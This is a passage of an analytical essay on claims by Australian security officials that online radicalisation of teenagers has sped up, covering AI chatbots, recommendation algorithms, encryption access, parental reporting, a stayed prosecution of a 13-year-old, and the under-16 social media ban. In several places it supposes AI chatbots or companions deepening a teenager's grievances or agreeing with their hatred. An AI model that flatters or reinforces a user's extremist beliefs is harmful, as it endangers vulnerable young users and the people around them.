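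So chatbots can change minds, and the direction depends heavily on the instructions they are given. That fits ISD's finding that the choice of chatbot affected risk far more than the topic or the extremity of the prompts. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, and the experiments measured belief rather than willingness to use violence. A 15-year-old who talks to an AI companion every night for months is in a very different situation, which could be more or less dangerous than a single structured debate.

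### What is causing the speed

Police have gone further than Burgess in naming AI as a cause. On 21 October 2026 Sandra Booth, an acting deputy commissioner of the AFP, told a parliamentary inquiry that radicalising or manipulating someone online used to take months or years and now takes days in some cases. According to *AI driving acceleration of online radicalization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, she said this "can be attributed to artificial intelligence", along with a "growing grievance generation", young people's search for purpose and belonging, and the sophistication of online networks. Burgess had described similar speeds but treated AI's effect as likely, while Booth presented it as already happening.

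In Xinhua's account, she gave the AFP's own judgement without citing a case in which AI had shortened the process, saying how many such cases there were or estimating how much each of the four causes contributed. Her view deserves attention because the AFP investigates these crimes and may well have seen examples, but nobody outside the force can check it from what she told the inquiry.

Booth also said AI was "lowering the skills required" to manipulate and radicalise victims, which makes it a tool for recruiters and abusers, whereas Burgess's most detailed account concerns feeds that reach teenagers without a recruiter. Booth's claim is plausible because an offender could use a chatbot to write convincing messages or keep up many conversations at once, and it fits the Australian cases in which other people played the main part. But manipulating someone isn't always radicalising them. The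 Australian Federal Police describe online groups that torment young people and promise to stop if the victims film themselves hurting themselves or someone else. A victim might give in within days without adopting any cause, and Booth's claim about speed covers these victims as well as those who are radicalised.

The AFP has described the same speed, but its statements vary in how much of it they attribute to AI. In May 2026 Barrett told a Senate hearing that radicalisation could now take days. AAP's *Online spaces, social media speeding up radicalisation* presents her remarks as a warning about social media and online spaces, and mentions AI as a possible remedy that the Five Eyes countries were considering using with technology companies. In her statement on the counter-terrorism online centre, Barrett attributed the speed "in part" to "existing and emerging technology".

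Officials have also named causes that have little to do with software. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP Opening statement* (February 2026) suggests that loneliness or a feeling of exclusion may be driving some radicalisation, as people who struggle to make connections look for forums. Nathan Smyth, a deputy secretary at the Department of Home Affairs, pointed to personal grievance. AAP's *Personal grievance driving violent youth radicalisation* reports his account of a teenager who had Nazi posters, Islamic State paraphernalia and videos of cartel beheadings, and who seemed more obsessed with violence than committed to any cause.

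It may be a mistake to assign each cause a share of the speed, because the causes could interact. Isolation could lead a teenager to a chatbot, the chatbot could deepen a grievance, and the grievance could change what appears in the teenager's feed. In that case AI would matter a great deal for isolated teenagers and hardly at all for others. It is more useful to ask whether the same teenager would have radicalised as quickly without AI, which can be partly answered.

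The easiest way to start testing AI's role is to look at timing. Burgess was already describing radicalisation in "days and weeks" before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots can only explain any acceleration since then. Police could look for evidence of their influence on seized devices, which may hold dated chatbot conversations, viewing histories and private messages. If a teenager's violent ideas first appear in messages with an older recruiter and the chatbot conversations come later, AI did not start the process, although it may have sped it up. The case for AI's role is much stronger if the chatbot conversations come first and the ideas grow more violent within them.

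Even a full set of such histories would cover only teenagers who became suspects. Many others use the same feeds and chatbots, and feel just as lonely or aggrieved, without coming to the attention of police. To find out whether AI use made a difference, researchers would need to compare the two groups, matching them for isolation, grievance and time spent on social media. Experiments could help with the early stages, for instance by switching off personalised recommendations for some volunteers and measuring what they go on to watch. No ethical experiment could follow the process through to violence, so evidence about the final stages will have to come from case files.

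## What he asked of platforms and parents, and what followed

In his 2025 assessment, Burgess said, "You cannot spy your way to less youth radicalisation." He has asked technology companies, parents, schools, health services and governments to act earlier, because once security agencies become involved "it is often too late". His claim about speed makes this request more urgent, because ASIO will usually be too late if a teenager can radicalise within weeks. It also makes the request harder to meet, because parents and teachers would also have little time to act.

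### Algorithms and extremist content

In February 2025 Burgess called on social media companies to "step up to the plate" and stop harmful algorithms from reaching vulnerable children, according to The New Daily's *‘Consider yourself warned’*. The official text of that month's assessment does not include this demand, and he did not explain what makes an algorithm harmful in the remarks The New Daily reports. At the Adelaide summit he had already urged companies to use AI to find and remove extremist content, according to HR Career's *ASIO boss outlines youth threat*. This fits what he said at the Press Club, that the best defence against hostile uses of AI is possibly AI itself.

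Moderation software can match an upload against known footage or estimate from its words and images whether it is extremist. It works best on material that clearly breaks a rule. Burgess says children often see milder material first. Much of that material is legal, and a company that removed all of it would probably also remove satire, news and ordinary political argument. Recommending it less often would be less restrictive, since anyone who looked for it could still find it.

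The main objection to both requests is that they give companies more power over what people may say and see. Burgess partly accepts this, and has said that regulation of social media must be balanced against free speech, free choice and the free market. In Adelaide he avoided recommending particular policies. His restraint leaves the companies to act voluntarily, often against their commercial interests.

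### Access to encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and recipient can read a message. At the Press Club in April 2024, Burgess said it was damaging ASIO's coverage in virtually all its priority counter-terrorism and counter-espionage cases. In 2021 he had said it was doing so in 97 per cent of priority counter-terrorism cases. He asked companies to find a way to give ASIO access to particular messages when it has a warrant. The Attorney-General can grant a warrant only if the case is serious enough and the access is targeted and proportionate.

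Burgess gave the example of an Australian who was sharing extremist material online and using encrypted messages. ASIO feared that Islamic State supporters overseas were encouraging the man to attack. Through surveillance, human sources and other methods, it eventually learned that several extremists abroad had encouraged him. Burgess said that if the man had been planning an attack, quick access to the messages could have meant the difference between life and death. The example is good evidence that encryption makes ASIO's investigations take more time and staff, but investigators still learned what they needed to know.

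Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has threatened to leave Australia if the government forces Signal to provide access to encrypted messages. ChannelNews' *Signal Threatens to Leave Australia Over Encryption Backdoor Demands* reports her argument that hackers and authoritarian regimes could exploit this access. The keys to an encrypted message are on the users' devices, so a company would have to change its software to comply with a warrant. For example, it could make the software able to secretly add an investigator to a conversation, but the software could then do this to any user.

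Burgess replied in a television interview that he wanted targeted and proportionate access under warrant, not mass surveillance, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Encryption Wars Continue as ASIO Demands Big Tech Unlock Private Messaging*. This addresses the fear that ASIO would read everybody's messages, but not Whittaker's objection about intruders acting without a warrant. Burgess told the Press Club that he did not want back doors or systemic weaknesses, but he did not describe a design that would avoid them. His best argument is that without access, ASIO can investigate fewer threats and sometimes has to use more invasive methods, such as searching a home.

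He also told the Press Club that he wanted no new laws, powers or resources, and was not asking the government to do anything. Within months he said he might soon use existing powers to compel companies to help. In *Australia Threatens to Force Companies to Break Encryption*, the security expert Schneier (2024) objects that these powers let the government force companies to build back doors. He thought the government had never used the strongest of them, an order called a technical capability notice. But The Nightly's *Encryption hampers ASIO and police operations and tech companies won’t talk* had reported Kershaw saying that police issued at least one order under these powers in early 2024. One of these accounts must be wrong, unless the police order was a weaker kind.

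Burgess's threat to use existing powers is consistent with his asking for no new ones. But he also said in the television interview that if companies refused to cooperate he would need "a private conversation" with the government, which is harder to reconcile with the Press Club speech.

Outside Australia, companies have responded to pressure more than to requests. Information Age's *Signal threatens to leave Australia over govt's backdoor push* reports that Telegram agreed to cooperate with authorities after the arrest of its chief executive, Pavel Durov. When the British government ordered Apple to build a back door in February 2025, Apple withdrew its end-to-end encrypted storage feature from British users. That supports the critics, because ordinary customers lost protection.

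The access Burgess wants would help mainly once ASIO already had a suspect, and would do little to prevent a teenager from radicalising. Encryption also limits what his request about extremist content could achieve, because a company that cannot read private messages on its servers cannot use AI to check them there.

### Parents, schools and health services

Burgess told the Adelaide summit that no responsible adult would let a child wander alleyways after dark or spend time with adult strangers, but that within a generation children had gained full access to the online equivalent. AAP reports that he asked families and carers to notice, and ask questions, when a young person spends excessive time online or views and shares inappropriate material. He admitted that it was hard to tell radicalisation from ordinary adolescence. Long hours online are common among teenagers, so they are a poor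 warning sign by themselves and a much weaker one than sharing beheading videos.

The Five Eyes agencies made a fuller appeal in December 2024, in their first joint public paper. *Five-Eyes Insights*, the version published by Canada's federal police, the RCMP, asks parents to understand what their children do online and to look for signs of radicalisation. It calls for schools, mental health services, social services and community groups to help before police have to respond. The agencies promise research with academics and earlier assessments of the threat a child poses, so that they can direct some children to support or to programmes for countering violent extremism. They also want families to receive support.

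The paper is vaguer about technology companies, saying that they have a role but not what they should change. It names Discord, Instagram, Roblox and TikTok as places where extremists may first approach minors, and says many people radicalise through both online and personal contact. It does not mention AI or recommendation algorithms, although ASIO helped to write it and Burgess had made his Press Club prediction eight months earlier.

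In the 2025 assessment, Burgess said early help works, particularly when parents are actively involved. He said ASIO had seen "multiple cases" in which teenagers who had advocated mass-casualty attacks turned away from violence. He did not give a number or say how often teenagers carried on despite their parents' efforts. Parents may also find it easier to help a child who was less committed to begin with.

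The Five Eyes paper shows what this help can involve. One New Zealand family enrolled a teenager in a youth group, limited time online and confiscated worrying items. The country's security service closed its investigation after judging that the teenager had little intent or ability to carry out an attack. In Canada, a boy who had threatened a female classmate worked with police and a non-government organisation, with his parents' cooperation, and later renounced his misogynist beliefs. These examples show that recovery is possible, but they don't show how common it is, because the agencies chose them.

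The Australian examples are less reassuring for parents because both ended in criminal sentences, while Britain and New Zealand each described a case that the authorities handled without charges. Police learned through a public hotline of the 14-year-old who threatened a school shooting. The education department confirmed that the child was known for racist behaviour, which supports Burgess's argument that schools can see trouble early.

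### When parents asked the police for help

In April 2021 a couple in Victoria told police that their 13-year-old son was watching Islamic State videos and had asked his mother to buy bomb-making ingredients. Burgess would later urge parents to do the same. The boy was autistic, had an IQ of 71 and had no friends. In *CDPP v Carrick (a pseudonym)* (2023), the Children's Court of Victoria describes how police treated him.

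Victoria Police first arranged a rehabilitation programme. The parents gave officers access to their home and to information about the boy's devices, school and psychologist, and an imam taught him about Islam. In July the psychologist reported that the boy's violent ideas seemed to have weakened since police became involved.

That same month, a joint counter-terrorism team of AFP, Victoria Police and ASIO members began a criminal investigation. An undercover officer befriended the boy online, posing both as a 24-year-old Muslim man in New South Wales and as a more extreme figure overseas. They chatted on 55 of the next 71 days, mostly about subjects such as food, school and aviation. The officer also told the boy that he would make a good sniper or suicide bomber. The parents and the psychologist did not know about the operation. The case manager asked for the boy's devices to be taken away,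 without success.

Police charged him in October 2021 with belonging to Islamic State and advocating terrorism. He had just turned 14, so prosecutors no longer had to overcome the legal presumption that a younger child cannot form criminal intent. Magistrate Fleming found that the team had waited until his birthday for this reason. A senior officer denied it, and Fleming called the denial implausible.

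In October 2023 Fleming permanently stayed the charges, a rare step that ends a prosecution when continuing it would be an abuse of the court's process. The magistrate accepted that the public expects police to do all they can against terrorism, but found that the undercover officer had encouraged the boy's fixation and doomed his rehabilitation. Police had argued that the programme was not working and that the boy's behaviour was escalating, but Fleming attributed the change to the two online personas.

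The AFP's psychologist had warned before the arrest that parents who discovered a secret investigation might become less willing to help. The main objection to Burgess's appeal to parents is that families who seek help may also be providing evidence against their child.

One case cannot show how police usually treat families. This operation took place three years before the Adelaide summit, and the court stopped the prosecution. ASIO belonged to the joint team, but the senior officers whose evidence Fleming rejected were police. The psychologist's report also supports Burgess's view that early help can work. But the court did not stop the prosecution until two years after the arrest, and parents cannot know in advance whether police will offer help, investigate or do both. The Five Eyes paper says Australia's national security hotline handles reports confidentially, which protects the caller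 but not necessarily the child. A clear public rule on how investigators may use what families tell a rehabilitation programme would probably reassure parents more than another appeal to come forward.

### Whether a spy chief should give this advice

Other critics question whether Burgess should be advising society. In *From spy chief to sociologist*, an opinion piece about the Lowy lecture, Sutton (2025) objects to Burgess's remark that "there's something not quite right with all our values". Sutton welcomes his public speeches but says he assessed social cohesion after conceding that ASIO has no power to investigate it, and neither defined the term nor gave evidence that cohesion was eroding. A recent survey by the Scanlon Foundation Research Institute had found most of its indicators reasonably stable over one to two years.

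Burgess can reply that ASIO must deal with communal and politically motivated violence, and that divisions in society can lead to both. He also told the 2025 audience that neither arrests nor regulation could solve the problem, so he was not claiming that ASIO could solve it alone. These points justify discussing social conditions, but Sutton is right to expect evidence for claims that outsiders can check. The objection is weaker against Burgess's advice on teenagers, which draws on ASIO's own cases, than against his comments on national values.

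### What governments did

Since December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents before the rule took effect and three months after. More than 85 per cent of under-16s still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds had encountered age checks, but 15 to 19 per cent reported using a fake account. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

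By June 2026 the government wanted tougher enforcement of the social media ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*). In July, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. There was no sign that children were turning to chatbots instead, but the ban had not reduced chatbot use either. The government defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*). These early results show little change, though a law that many people break can still change habits over time.

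Better enforcement could matter for Burgess's concern, because at least half of the minors ASIO has investigated were 15 or younger when the investigation began. But the rule governs who may hold an account, not what an algorithm recommends to a 16-year-old or to a younger child who gets past the checks.

The federal plan for an age limit predated Burgess's speech. He was the keynote speaker at the summit where the communications minister discussed the limit, but AAP reports that the prime minister had already written to state leaders about it. Burgess added a security argument to a campaign that was well under way. The summit also had a broader purpose. According to the South Australian Government's *ASIO Director-General to address Social Media Summit*, it was to open with a video by Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist known for a book on the collapse of young people's mental health.

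His influence is better documented elsewhere. The Parliament of Australia chapter on online extremism quotes his prediction about AI. The AFP and ASIO say in their joint release, *Five-Eyes security and law enforcement agencies release joint authored analysis*, that the Five Eyes paper informs the government's counter-terrorism and violent extremism strategy. Burgess welcomed that strategy in February 2025, especially its measures on young people and support for families. The agencies do not say which measures came from their paper.

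Governments have also started to regulate the technologies. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has registered industry codes that cover AI companions and aim to protect children from sexual, violent and self-harm content. But a companion that agreed with a teenager's hatred might not produce any such content. A proposed digital duty of care comes closer to what Burgess asked of platforms. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers provisions on risk assessments, seriously harmful material and protections for children.

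Parliament's intelligence committee has taken up radicalisation in the inquiry that received ASIO's October 2026 submission on algorithms and echo chambers. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which heard Booth's evidence that AI was speeding up radicalisation, delivered its final report in November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* counts more than 40 recommendations, including an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on the technology. The article's summary, written for small businesses, does not mention radicalisation. A regulator could set rules for chatbots that reinforce extremist beliefs, but the government has not yet made the committee's recommendations law.
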